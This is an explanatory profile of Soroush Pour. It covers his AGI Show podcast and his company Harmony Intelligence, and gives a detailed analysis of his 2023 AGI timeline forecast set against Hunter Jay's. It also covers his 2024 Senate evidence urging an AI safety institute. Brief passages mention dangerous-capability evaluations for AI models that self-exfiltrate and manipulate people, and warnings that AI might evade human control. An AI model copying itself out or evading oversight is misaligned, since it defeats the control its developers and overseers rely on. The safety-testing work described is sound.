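# Soroush Pour on AGI timelines and catastrophic risk

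## Who Soroush Pour is and where the views are recorded

Soroush Pour is a technology entrepreneur and software engineer. Pour hosted The AGI Show, a podcast about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly what a person can, will arrive. Pour also co-founded Harmony Intelligence, which began by testing advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and now sells security reviews of software. In June 2023, Pour gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2068. Pour's public warnings came in 2024, in evidence on AI threats to an Australian Senate committee and in an October talk in favour of compulsory safety testing. To judge whether these urgent warnings are consistent with such a distant forecast, a reader needs to know what Pour said, when, and in what capacity.

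### From software to AI safety

Pour's career began in software and security. According to Harmony Intelligence's March 2025 press release announcing its first large investment, Pour met Alex Browne, the company's other founder, at Duke University. Both then joined Plaid, a San Francisco company whose software connects financial apps to banks, when it had fewer than 20 employees. Pour set up Plaid's first cybersecurity team. Pour later became head of technology at Vow, a Sydney company that grows meat from animal cells, and led a 35-person research and development team there.

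Around the time of the investment, Pour explained the move to AI in an interview in Stockhead's *Australian AI hacking helper attracts big investors*. Six or seven years earlier, Pour had thought that work on climate change and sustainability would matter most, which led to the job at Vow. But Pour had also followed AI since about 2014, and at some point concluded that it was "coming really fast and we're really not ready for it".

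Stackforce's *Soroush J. Pour*, a third-party copy of Pour's professional profile, dates the change. It lists a sabbatical from January to July 2023, which Pour spent meeting people in AI safety, building projects, recording the podcast and attending ARENA, a London training course for engineers who want to do safety research. Pour's reason, according to the profile, was an expectation that very capable AI, in time fully autonomous and general, would shape the 21st century more than any other development. That expectation covers a whole century, so it is compatible with AGI arriving in the 2030s or the 2060s. Pour made the remark about AI "coming really fast" almost two years after the forecast but attached no year to it, so it cannot serve as a revised timeline.

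### The AGI Show

On the podcast's home page, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour*, Pour asks when the world will create an AI that matches human-level capabilities, what that world will look like, and how people can make sure it is a good one. In an early forum post, *The AGI Show podcast*, Pour described working full-time on AGI alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the aims its makers intend. Pour wanted to reach listeners with a technical education but no background in alignment, and promised to explain the jargon. Pour planned a run of episodes on when AGI might arrive, followed by a run on how to respond.

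The first part covers episodes 1 to 6. Logan Riggs Smith, an alignment researcher, was the first guest, with Hunter Jay as co-host. Episode 2 featured Browne, then a machine learning engineer. Episode 3 featured Jack Kendall, chief technology officer of the chip company Rain.AI, and episode 4 featured Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon who had won a well-known prediction contest in 2022. Browne returned for episode 5, four months after the first conversation. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime, and Browne now expected AGI sooner.

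Pour and Jay recorded episode 6, *Will we see AGI this decade?* (2023), on 18 June 2023, and Pour released it on 20 July. They drew on the earlier interviews to make their own forecasts, which they published as a table. Because it includes Pour's own forecasts as host, the episode is a different kind of evidence from the five before it. Pour and Jay disagreed, chiefly about the hardware and the kind of training that AGI would need.

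Those six episodes were not a survey of expert opinion, and two of the five people who discussed dates with Pour were close associates of his. Browne had worked with him at several companies. Jay is the founder and chief executive of Ripe Robotics, which builds fruit-picking robots, and Stackforce lists Pour as an investor in that company from December 2019 and a board member from July 2021. Agreement among them would therefore carry less weight than agreement among strangers, though these ties do not make their arguments worse.

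From episode 7 on, the discussion is mostly about what to do about AGI. Richard Dazeley, a professor at Deakin University, discussed technical and governmental responses. Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact and Ryan Kidd of the MATS programme talked about how newcomers can train for safety work, and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI talked about how to expand that work. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy surveyed the main lines of alignment research. Rob Miles, who makes videos on AI safety, spoke about public education, and Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, spoke about the limits of present training methods. In episode 13, though, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, discussed evidence that AI researchers had come to expect AGI sooner.

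Pour released the latest episode on 19 June 2024. In May 2026, Pour's page for the show still listed 15 episodes, 14 of them numbered.

### Harmony Intelligence

Pour and Browne started Harmony Intelligence in 2023. Airtree, the company's lead investor, gives that year on its page *Harmony Intelligence*, and Stackforce gives July 2023, the month after the forecast. Built In's company profile, also titled *Harmony Intelligence*, gives 2024, but Pour called the company one year old in October 2024, which favours 2023.

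Harmony Intelligence first worked on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm to a whole society or more, whether because people misuse AI or lose control of it. In an early job advertisement, the company said it wanted to measure AI models' capabilities, including skill in hacking and in biology that an attacker could use, manipulating people, and copying themselves out of their developer's computers and multiplying. It used evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail or cause harm.

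In *Third-Party Evals*, a short talk on 24 October, Pour (2024) described Harmony's first year. Harmony was a public benefit company, which Pour explained as one whose mission ranks equally with shareholder returns. Its four research engineers had worked on evaluations with two leading AI laboratories, a major government and a research funder. They typically measured one specific catastrophic risk in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time. Most of this work concerned hacking and model autonomy. The company had also published two papers, one on automated red-teaming and one, with the MIT FutureTech group, on a public database of AI risks.

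Five months later the business had changed direction. Harmony raised US$3 million in March 2025 from the venture capital firm Airtree, which led the round, and more than 30 other investors. Startup Daily's *US-Australian cybersecurity startup hacks $4.75 million Seed round* (2025) gives the sum in Australian dollars and describes the planned product as automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a customer's systems with permission and reports the security holes it finds. Pour told Stockhead that such a system could do in minutes what had taken a human researcher hours, days or weeks. The company was then still working out the product with early customers.

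The founders presented this as a narrower version of the same mission. Harmony Intelligence tells job applicants that it has evaluated the safety of frontier models and now focuses on AI risks related to cybersecurity, because securing humanity's future requires protecting people from cyberattacks. Pour called cybersecurity the first part of a larger problem. The daily work is different, however, since an evaluator of frontier models tells a developer or a government what a new model might do to the world, while a penetration tester tells a company where its own software is weak.

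The most recent descriptions of the business available in December 2026 date from that spring. In April, CybersecTools, a directory of security products, listed the business as selling audits of web applications. An AI agent looks for vulnerabilities in the customer's code, and human experts check what it finds. The customer buys the finished audit and does not have to learn a new tool. In March, Built In put the staff at five and listed the new product alongside the old mission statement about the "safe flourishing of humanity". Neither description lists testing of frontier models as a service.

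### What each source can show

Pour's views survive in a handful of places, and they differ in kind as well as in date.

| Date | Source | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2023 | Pour's forecast table | Pour's own years for AGI and later stages, with brief reasons |
| 18 June 2023 | Pour's debate with Jay | How Pour defended the forecast, and where Jay disagreed |
| 2023 to June 2024 | The other podcast episodes | Which questions and guests Pour thought worth an audience's time |
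| 2024 | Evidence to the Australian Senate committee | The dangers Pour put before legislators, and the remedies |
| 24 October 2024 | Pour's talk on third-party evaluations | Pour's case for testing, from a year of doing it |
| March 2025 | Harmony Intelligence's press release | How Pour described AI-powered attacks when raising money for defences |
| About March 2025 | Stockhead's interview | Pour's recollection of the move into AI |

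Only the first two contain Pour's own dates for AGI. The other episodes contain many hours of talk about timelines under Pour's name, but a host's question about whether AGI could come within ten years is not a prediction. Browne's shorter timeline in episode 5 is Browne's alone, even though the two later founded a company together. The two papers have several authors, and Harmony's advertisements and web pages present a firm's position, so these also need care before they are attributed to Pour personally.

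Pour's commercial interests also changed between the entries. Pour made the forecast during a sabbatical, before Harmony existed. By October 2024 Pour ran a company that tested models, and a law requiring such tests would have brought it customers. By March 2025 the same company was selling protection against AI-powered attacks, so it had a reason to emphasize them. None of this shows that Pour's warnings were insincere, and Pour was worried about AI before the company existed. But unlike a simple report of Pour's opinion, the later statements need outside evidence to support them.

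### AGI, superintelligence and intelligence explosion

Pour's forecast depends on three definitions. Pour defines AGI as an AI system that can do most, if not all, of the "economically and politically useful tasks" that people do. These include physical tasks as well as mental ones, so a program that outperformed every lawyer and mathematician but could not run a kitchen or a building site would not qualify. Other people use a less demanding definition that covers only mental work, so a podcast guest's AGI date may not refer to the same event as Pour's.

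Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that significantly exceeds humans at most or all of those same tasks. An intelligence explosion is at least a hundredfold increase in the world's total intelligence in less than ten years. Over a full decade, that would be growth of about 58% a year, or a doubling every eighteen months. Pour gives no unit for measuring intelligence, so the threshold is more an indication of scale than a test anyone could run.

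The forecast gives the years by which Pour sees a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that an event has happened, except that an intelligence explosion has no 90% year. The 50% year is also called the median. An invented example shows how to read them:

If a forecaster gives 2030, 2040 and 2070 as the 10%, 50% and 90% years for AGI, they think there is a 10% chance it arrives by 2030, a 50% chance it arrives by 2040, and a 10% chance it still hasn't arrived by 2070.

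The gaps between the years matter as much as the years themselves. This forecaster puts 40% of the probability in the ten years after 2030 and another 40% in the thirty years after 2040, so the average chance per year drops from 4 percentage points to about 1.3. If two of the years coincide, the forecaster has put all the probability between them into a single year, which is seldom intended. A forecaster who thinks it more than 10% likely that the event will never happen has no 90% year. An event that arrives before the 10% year does not by itself prove the forecaster careless, since a good forecaster should expect that one time in ten.

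### Biological anchors

Pour's reasoning also relies on a method called biological anchors, which estimates when developers will have enough computing power to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in the field, explains that the method treats computing power as the key bottleneck because a forecaster can measure it. The first step is to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take. Cotra took reference points from nature, including the computation in a human brain, in a lifetime of learning and in the whole of evolution. Because these differ enormously, Cotra spread the probability across them and reserved 10% for the possibility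 that all of them were too low. The second step is to project how fast the supply of computation will grow as chips, budgets and algorithms improve.

The date then follows from what Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls simple division. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If transformative AI needed 10³³, ten billion times as many, and the effective supply of computing power grew tenfold every three years, the gap would close in thirty years, in 2050. If the true requirement were a thousand times smaller, the date would come nine years earlier. These round numbers are only illustrative, but Cotra's own results were similar, with about a 46% chance that the necessary computing power would be within reach by 2050 and an overall median of 2050 for transformative AI itself. In August 2022 Cotra moved the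 median to 2040. Pour made the forecast ten months later, and its dates depend heavily on whether estimates of this kind are right or too high.

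## The June 2023 forecast and its reasoning

Pour's forecast of 18 June 2023, made for episode 6 of the podcast, covers three events.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2043 | 2068 | No reliable year |
| ASI | 2053 | 2088 | 2180 |
| Intelligence explosion | 2063 | 2098 | None, because Pour saw at least a 10% chance that it is impossible |

Pour's table gives 2068 as both the 50% and the 90% year for AGI, with identical explanations. This looks like a copying mistake, so the forecast has no reliable 90% year for AGI. Taken literally, the table would put a 40% chance on AGI arriving in a single year. It would also conflict with the ASI forecast. Pour expected ASI 10 to 30 years after AGI, so a 90% chance of AGI by 2068 would imply a 90% chance of ASI by about 2098, but he gave 2180. Subtracting 30 years from 2180 suggests a 90% year of about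 2150 for AGI, though Pour did not give that figure.

The medians for AGI and ASI are better supported. Jay (2024) repeats them as 2068 and 2088 in *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, and Pour read and commented on that essay before Jay published it.

Pour put a 10% probability on AGI arriving in the first twenty years, an average of half a percentage point a year, and 40% on it arriving in the next twenty-five, an average of 1.6 points a year. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, his forecast implies roughly a one in five chance of AGI by 2050.

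### The median case: 2068

Pour reached 2068 by adding three waits to the date of the forecast:

2023 + 25 (better hardware) + 10 (sequential reinforcement learning and other data gathering) + 10 (physical and other remaining tasks) = 2068

The first wait assumes that biological anchors are correct, meaning that AGI needs about as much computing power as comparisons with brains and evolution suggest. Pour thought the necessary hardware was about 25 years away, or around 2048. That is close to Cotra's original median of 2050 for transformative AI and later than her revised median of 2040. Pour did not say which version he meant. Using 2040 instead of 2048 in the same sum would give AGI in 2060.

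Pour accepted the biological anchors in this case, but his AGI date falls about two decades after Cotra's original median because he saw computing power as only the first of three bottlenecks.

The second wait is for training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour. The training is sequential when each attempt has to wait for the result of the one before. An invented example shows why faster computers may not help much:

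An AI learning to run a farm plants a crop, waits for the harvest, and changes its methods for the next season. A thousand farms would teach it far more about the first season than one would, but ten seasons of learning from its own decisions still take ten years.

A good simulation of the farm would avoid the problem, since a computer can run many seasons in an hour. So the wait depends on how many useful skills an AI can learn only in the real world, at its speed. Pour allowed ten years for this and for gathering other data, but did not list the skills or explain the number.

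The third wait, also ten years, is for AI to match people at physical work and whatever else remains.

The most questionable part of the sum is its assumption that each wait begins only when the previous one has ended. Engineers can improve robots while chip makers improve chips, and nobody needs the final hardware to start collecting data. If the second and third waits ran at the same time, the sum would give 2058. If both ran during the wait for hardware, it would give 2048. But some training may be impossible until the hardware exists, and any of the three waits could be longer than Pour allowed.

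### The early case: 2043

For the 10% year, Pour described a world in which progress is easier. In that world, the biological anchors are too high, and developers can reach AGI on existing hardware with only incremental improvements, training mostly on existing data and synthetic (computer-generated) data. AI matches people at cognitive work by 2033, though at a high cost per hour, and the physical and other remaining tasks take another ten years.

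Here are the two cases side by side. The 2058 date is inferred from Pour's steps.

| Stage | Early case (10%) | Median case (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient hardware | 2023 | About 2048 |
| AI matches people at cognitive work | 2033 | About 2058 (inferred) |
| AI matches people at physical and remaining work too (AGI) | 2043 | 2068 |

The two AGI dates are 25 years apart, which is exactly the length of the wait for hardware in the median case. Someone who accepts the rest of that case but thinks the hardware of 2023 was good enough also gets the early date (2023 + 10 + 10 = 2043). The early case includes other favourable conditions, such as plentiful training data, but the hardware wait alone accounts for the difference between the dates. On Pour's reasoning, strong evidence that the biological anchors are too high should therefore move the median most of the way towards 2043.

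Pour described a plausible course of events for each percentage and then added up the years. This makes his reasoning easy to follow and criticise, but it barely covers the cases in between, such as one where hardware takes ten years and AGI arrives in 2053. He also did not say how likely he thought each of the early case's conditions was, so nobody can check how they combine to make 10%.

### What counting physical work does

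Counting physical work adds about ten years to both of Pour's AGI dates. Without it, the dates are 2033 and about 2058, which can be compared with forecasts of AI that does only desk work.

The 2058 date is less certain than the 2033 one. Pour himself named 2033 as the year AI would match people at cognitive tasks, but for the median case he said only that physical "and other remaining tasks" come last. Some of those remaining tasks could be desk work, in which case AI would not match people at every cognitive task until after 2058.

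The difference matters for judging whether Pour's later warnings fit the forecast. His median was decades away, in 2068, but he also thought there was roughly a one in ten chance that AI would match people at cognitive work within ten years. The figure is rough because he attached the 10% to AGI in 2043, not to this earlier step. AI might match people at cognitive work by 2033 and then take more than a decade to master physical work, or it might reach the first step later and the second one faster. The high hourly cost would limit the system's use at first, but a government or a large company might still be able to pay for it.

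Pour's estimate of ten years for physical work is open to dispute. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation about when AI could become fully self-sufficient, Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives a median of fifty years, less than a 10% chance within twenty, and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Lee argues that practical barriers always make robotics take longer than people expect. Full self-sufficiency is a different milestone from Pour's AGI, so these estimates don't apply directly to his forecast. But if Lee is right about robots, Pour's final ten years are too short, and AGI as Pour defines it could come long after AI has matched people at desk work.

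### From AGI to superintelligence

Pour thought that if people can build AGI, they can probably build ASI too, and that doing so "shouldn't be much harder". He therefore put ASI 10 to 30 years after AGI. In his early case, AGI arrives in 2043 and ASI in 2053, and in his median case they arrive in 2068 and 2088.

The gap between AGI and ASI grows because Pour treated AGI's arrival date as evidence of how hard the problem is. If AGI comes early, general intelligence was easier to build than many people thought and ASI should be fairly easy as well, but if AGI comes late, ASI is likely to be hard too. This stretches the forecast, whereas a constant gap of ten years would put the median for ASI at 2078.

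There is a case for the opposite pattern. If AGI came late, developers would have much more computing power, which they could use at once to run more copies or train larger systems. AGI as Pour defines it could also do AI research, an economically useful task, so it might speed up the next stage whenever it arrived. Pour mentions neither effect in explaining the 10-to-30-year range. Jay's medians for AGI and ASI were only three years apart.

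### The intelligence explosion

Pour expected an intelligence explosion within about ten years of ASI, which gives 2063 in the early case and 2098 in the median case. He considered an explosion highly likely once ASI exists, as long as no strong limits prevent further growth. But he also saw a chance of about 10% or more that an explosion is impossible, so the probability that one has happened can never exceed about 90%.

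That doubt should also delay the median a little. Suppose there is exactly a 90% chance that an explosion is possible, and that it then always follows ASI by ten years. The chance of an explosion by 2098 would be 90% of the 50% chance of ASI by 2088, or 45%. For the chance of an explosion to reach 50%, the chance of ASI would need to be about 56%. A straight line between Pour's 50% and 90% years for ASI reaches that level in about 2101, which puts the median for the explosion in about 2111. The thirteen-year discrepancy is small for a forecast this distant, but it suggests that Pour added a round ten years to each ASI date without calculating the combined probability.

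An explosion also might not have to wait for ASI. A very large number of AGI systems, none of them smarter than a person, might be enough for the hundredfold growth in Pour's definition, depending on how much computing power each one needed and how one adds up intelligence.

### What the podcast guests contributed

Pour drew on episodes 1 to 5 for the forecast. The show's published notes do not give a forecast year for any of the guests, but they do include some of the evidence he had.

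In November 2022, Jay and Pour spoke to Logan Riggs Smith about timelines in the first episode, *When will AGI arrive?*, and gave listeners links to Cotra's report on biological anchors and to an analysis of it. Seven months later, Pour made the biological anchors method central to his own forecast. This does not mean that Riggs Smith shared Pour's dates or accepted the method's results.

Ryan Kupyn is the only one of the four guests on those episodes for whom Pour's notes mention a forecasting record. According to the notes for episode 4, Kupyn won a prediction contest against more than 500 other entrants. The contest was for 2022, however, and success at predicting one year's events is weak evidence of skill at predicting something decades away. Kupyn also recommended a book on how emotion can drive forecasts, which he said was a useful reminder to be mindful of his own emotions.

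Alex Browne is the only guest whose notes show which way his forecast had moved. He returned in May 2023 with a shorter timeline, and Pour listed the results behind the change. GPT-4 had passed the bar exam with a score in the top 10%, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 still solved only 3 of 45 difficult programming problems, but its predecessor had solved none.

Another of Browne's examples bears directly on the last ten years of Pour's forecast. Researchers working on PaLM-E, a language model adapted to control robots, had found that general knowledge learned from text carried over well to robotics, where training data is much scarcer. If that holds widely, progress on desk work should also speed up progress on physical work, and the two stages should overlap. The reading list for episode 6 included a similar item about a robot dog that learned to walk in an hour.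 Walking is a small part of physical work, and one quick success does not show that a robot could soon learn to build a house or nurse a patient. Still, Pour had encountered this evidence by the time of the forecast, and he kept a separate ten years for physical and remaining tasks in both cases.

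## The dispute with Hunter Jay and the evidence since 2023

Hunter Jay and Pour used the same definitions in episode 6, but their median dates for AGI were 39 years apart. Jay gave even odds of AGI by 2029 and of ASI by 2032. He knew first-hand how difficult physical work was. According to Pour's notes for the episode, he had designed and built his company's first four fruit-picking robots himself.

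| Forecast | Jay | Pour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of AGI by | 2029 | 2068 |
| 90% chance of AGI by | 2060 | No reliable year |
| 50% chance of ASI by | 2032 | 2088 |

A year later, in *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, Jay gave the 2060 figure and called his 2029 date very uncertain. Even so, his 90% year is eight years before Pour's median. He wrote that he and Pour still had not really resolved their disagreement.

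In the essay, Jay also answers other sceptics, chiefly Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Scaling Myths*, and he seldom says whose argument he is answering. Pour's table and podcast notes list four obstacles: hardware, sequential reinforcement learning, gathering other data, and physical work. Much of the essay is about a different doubt, whether language models can handle problems unlike those in their training data, and neither the table nor the notes show that Pour raised it.

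AGI's arrival could soon provide strong evidence for Jay's forecast, but evidence for Pour's can build up only slowly. If Pour's first 10% is spread evenly over the years to 2043, he gave AGI about a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, while Jay gave it 50%. Its arrival by then would favour Jay's forecast by about fifteen to one, but if it hasn't arrived, that would favour Pour's by only two to one, because Jay thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. In December 2026 no AI system could do most of the physical work that people do, so AGI in their sense had not arrived, and the evidence so far bears on the separate arguments.

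### Brain comparisons and hardware

Pour's 25-year wait for better hardware depends on the biological anchors. There is a reasonable case for relying on them, because nobody can measure what AGI needs until someone builds it, and the brain is the only working example of general intelligence.

Jay's objection is that the brain gives almost no guidance. Estimates of its computing power run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, a range of sixteen orders of magnitude, and the best supercomputers of 2024 reached about 10¹⁸. His own estimate starts with a simple product:

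10¹⁰ neurons × 10³ synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second = 10¹⁵ operations per second

He then allows up to a thousand times more for anything the product leaves out, such as interactions between synapses. That gives 10¹⁸ at most, so a 2024 supercomputer could already match a brain.

The range is also too wide to prove that existing hardware is good enough. If every power of ten in it were equally likely, 10¹⁸ would have about a 38% chance of being sufficient. That weighting is arbitrary, but it suggests that sufficient hardware was a serious possibility in 2024, even based on brain comparisons alone.

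Jay's figures also describe how much computation is needed to run a mind, while Cotra's method estimates how much is needed to train one. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by Jay's figures a brain performs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations in its first thirty years. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need no more than that. But a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and Cotra's range for the computation in all of evolution is 10²⁶ to 10⁵². Jay rejects the comparison with evolution because birds needed an immense number of generations to become fast fliers, while engineers built faster aircraft without repeating that process. The analogy shows that engineers need not match evolution's total, but it doesn't show how much less computation they will need.

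Better algorithms can also reduce the need for hardware. Jay cites an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given result every eight or nine months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to three years. Together, these rates would close the ten-billion-fold gap in the earlier illustration in about 18 years instead of 30, even if budgets never grew.

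Hardware still matters, since by the same estimate better algorithms account for only about 35% of the improvement in language models since 2014. But Cotra's dates have moved towards Jay's view. Jay's essay gives her later median as 2036, though he notes that a change of definition may explain the last four years of the shift. Nobody yet knows how much computing power AGI needs, but an estimate of about 2048 for hardware adequate for cognitive work now looks too late.

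### Training data and sequential learning

Pour allowed ten years for sequential reinforcement learning and the gathering of other data. Jay responds most fully to the concern about data. In 2022, forecasters expected developers to run out of good public text by 2024. By 2024, they had moved that date to 2028, mainly because better filtering had yielded five times as much usable text and developers had found that they could usually train on the same text more than once. Pictures, sound and video would add enough material for several more years.

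Developers can also generate data in fields where a computer can check the answers. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned from millions of games against itself, and Jay expects the same approach to work in mathematics and programming. He leaves open whether skill in those two fields would be enough for AI to start improving itself.

None of this fully answers Pour's point about sequence, since having a lot of data does not help if each lesson depends on the result of the last. Jay's best reply is simulation. His sketch of a possible AGI design includes twenty trillion steps of reinforcement learning on artificial problems in mathematics, engineering and games. But a manager learns whether a new hire was a good choice only after months of working together, and no program can reliably simulate those months. The wait Pour describes is most plausible for work of this kind.

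Jay also published dated predictions, which make parts of the dispute easier to check. He used three broad bands to rate his confidence that a general AI system would match people at each task.

| Task | By end of 2026 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Build most software that would take an engineer under a week | 20–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
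| Generally succeed at computer tasks that need over an hour of planning and adaptation | Under 20% | 20–80% | Over 80% |
| Control a humanoid robot well enough for some commercial work | 20–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Control a humanoid robot as well as a person in most everyday tasks | Under 20% | 20–80% | Over 80% |

Jay's prediction about mathematics came true well before its deadline. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on that year's olympiad problems.

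AI has also improved quickly at software work. In 2024, Jay wrote that the best models did well on programming tasks that take a person less than about fifteen minutes. By December 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jay had thought it unlikely that AI would generally succeed at hour-long computer tasks by then, so even he may have been too cautious about software.

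Mathematics and programming suit AI training unusually well because a computer can immediately check a proof or run a program. Much other desk work has no such test. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, reviewed the signs of faster progress in 2026 and noted that models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks. So Pour's ten-year wait looks too long for mathematics and programming, but it could still hold for jobs that people learn slowly through experience.

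### Physical work and overlapping stages

Pour expected that once AI matched people at cognitive tasks, it would take another ten years to match them at physical and other remaining work. Jay's predictions don't allow for that gap, because in all three years he gave the same odds to a robot that handles most everyday tasks as to an AI that handles long computer tasks.

Some of Jay's own evidence suggests that physical skills could lag. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests in June 2024. The best system scored 88% on a test of difficult mathematics problems, against a forecast of 32%, but 77.5% on a test of recognising actions in videos, against a forecast of 83%. Jay presents the results as a sign of rapid progress overall, and suggests that video fell short because researchers had turned their attention to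 language. But robots need to understand what they see, and progress there was slower than forecasters expected.

Self-driving cars provide evidence for both sides. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. AI can therefore do a demanding physical job without first matching people at everything else. But automating that one job took more than ten years, and it did not require robotic hands.

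The same example bears on the order of Pour's stages. Waymo did not wait for AI to match people at desk work before it put cars on the road, so at least part of the physical stage is already under way. The effect on Pour's median depends on how far his two ten-year stages overlap and on whether the hardware wait is real:

| | Stages follow one another | Stages overlap fully |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware takes 25 years | 2068 | 2058 |
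| The hardware of 2023 is enough | 2043 | 2033 |

The stages probably would not overlap fully, because some physical skills may have to wait for better reasoning. A robot that can nurse a patient, for example, needs good judgement as well as dexterity. If the stages overlapped by half, the median would move from 2068 to 2063. The time needed to manufacture robots does not affect the median, because Pour's definition concerns what a system can do, not how many copies exist.

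As the table shows, the wait for hardware accounts for 25 of the 39 years between the two medians, and the order of the stages accounts for up to 10. The last four come from Jay's faster pace, since he expected everything to take about six years from 2023, while a single one of Pour's stages takes ten. Jay did not calculate his date this way, but the comparison explains why evidence about hardware matters more to Pour's median than evidence about robots.

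### Recent forecasts

Some forecasters expect major changes even before Jay's dates. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the research group AI Futures Project, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. The scenario describes one possible course of events, so that date is not a median forecast. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in an interview summarised by Reed (2026) that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

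Jay's expectations seem to have changed little. In a 2026 letter, *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he warned that AI might become able to evade human control in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. That range is close to his earlier medians, although he gave no new median for AGI.

Other researchers expect a longer wait, and even close colleagues can disagree widely. On a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Ege Erdil expected to wait two or three times as long as Matthew Barnett for key milestones. These included sustained economic growth of at least 5% a year, which differs from AGI as Pour defines it.

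Surveys of AI researchers give later dates, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *AI researchers expect AGI sooner*, Pour (2024) discussed a 2023 survey with Katja Grace, whose group AI Impacts conducted it. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The previous year's survey had given 2061. For the full automation of every occupation, however, the date in the 2023 survey was 2116. Both questions include physical work, and Pour's 2068 falls between the two answers. The survey predates the results in mathematics and software described above, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now.

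Even recent forecasts call for caution because they change quickly. Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had grown longer over the past year, but by the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward shorter ones. He also thought the new evidence of acceleration was less decisive than it first appeared. Most forecasts for cognitive work now fall well before Pour's implied median of about 2058, but few of them cover when robots will match people at physical work.

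### Whether Pour has revised the date

A search of Pour's podcast pages, talks, interviews and posts up to December 2026 found no revised AGI date. Pour presents none of the eight numbered episodes after the debate with Jay as a new forecast of his own. The most likely place for one was his conversation with Grace, recorded in February 2024 and released that June. His notes for it contain no date from him, but they are only an outline, so he could have mentioned one in passing in the recording.

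Pour's other statements are too vague to replace the 2023 table. In *Artificial General Intelligence Podcast*, an undated announcement of the show, he wrote that human-like AI was "closer than most think - probably in our lifetimes". This fits his median, since many adults alive in 2023 can expect to live until 2068. In an interview with Stockhead in about March 2025, he recalled seeing how quickly AI would "take over a lot of the economy", but he did not name a year. His October 2024 talk gives no date for AGI either.

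His 2024 warning about the next generation of models, quoted in Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, also does not imply an early date for AGI. A model could help criminals break into computers long before any system could do most human jobs.

The latest direct evidence of Pour's view on timing is Jay's 2024 essay. Jay wrote, in the present tense, that Pour thought machines smarter than people were unlikely for at least a few decades. Pour had read the draft. It is unknown whether he still thought so in late 2026.

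## Catastrophic risks and the case for independent testing

Pour asked Australian senators for urgent action on AI in 2024, the same year that Jay described him as expecting smarter-than-human machines to be decades away. The final report of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (2024), *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists him as a witness in Canberra on 16 August 2024. He testified alongside Greg Sadler, chief executive of the policy charity Good Ancestors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also gave evidence that day.

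### The evidence to the Senate

Sadler also speaks for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that published Pour's main statement in its release about the hearing. Pour warned that the next generation of AI models "could pose grave risks to public safety". If the government failed to do the work needed to remove those risks, he said, "the outcomes could be catastrophic". He wanted Australia to urgently create an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. He also argued that an institute would help build a new export industry. It is unclear whether he spoke these exact words to the senators or wrote them for the release.

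Stockhead also quotes Pour as saying in his evidence that "humanity already faces AI-powered threats". His more serious claim was about models that developers had not yet released.

The serious claim is hard to weigh because both of its key sentences depend on the word "could". A search of Pour's public statements up to December 2026 found no probability for catastrophe or human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that others in the field give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Pour may think a catastrophe is likely, or unlikely but still worth great effort to prevent.

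Pour was close to official opinion in calling the risk catastrophic. In November 2023, Australia and 27 other signatories had agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Senate Select Committee cites the declaration in its four paragraphs on catastrophic risk, where it draws on Good Ancestors' submission and does not quote Pour.

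Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors also sent the committee five joint written answers after the hearing. One covers the funding and structure of a safety institute, and another compares how the Canadian and European AI laws would work in Australia. Because the answers are joint, they are not evidence of Pour's personal views.

### Misuse and loss of control

The company description in the release lists election manipulation, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control as dangers. Stockhead's summary of Pour's Senate warning includes all of these except loss of control.

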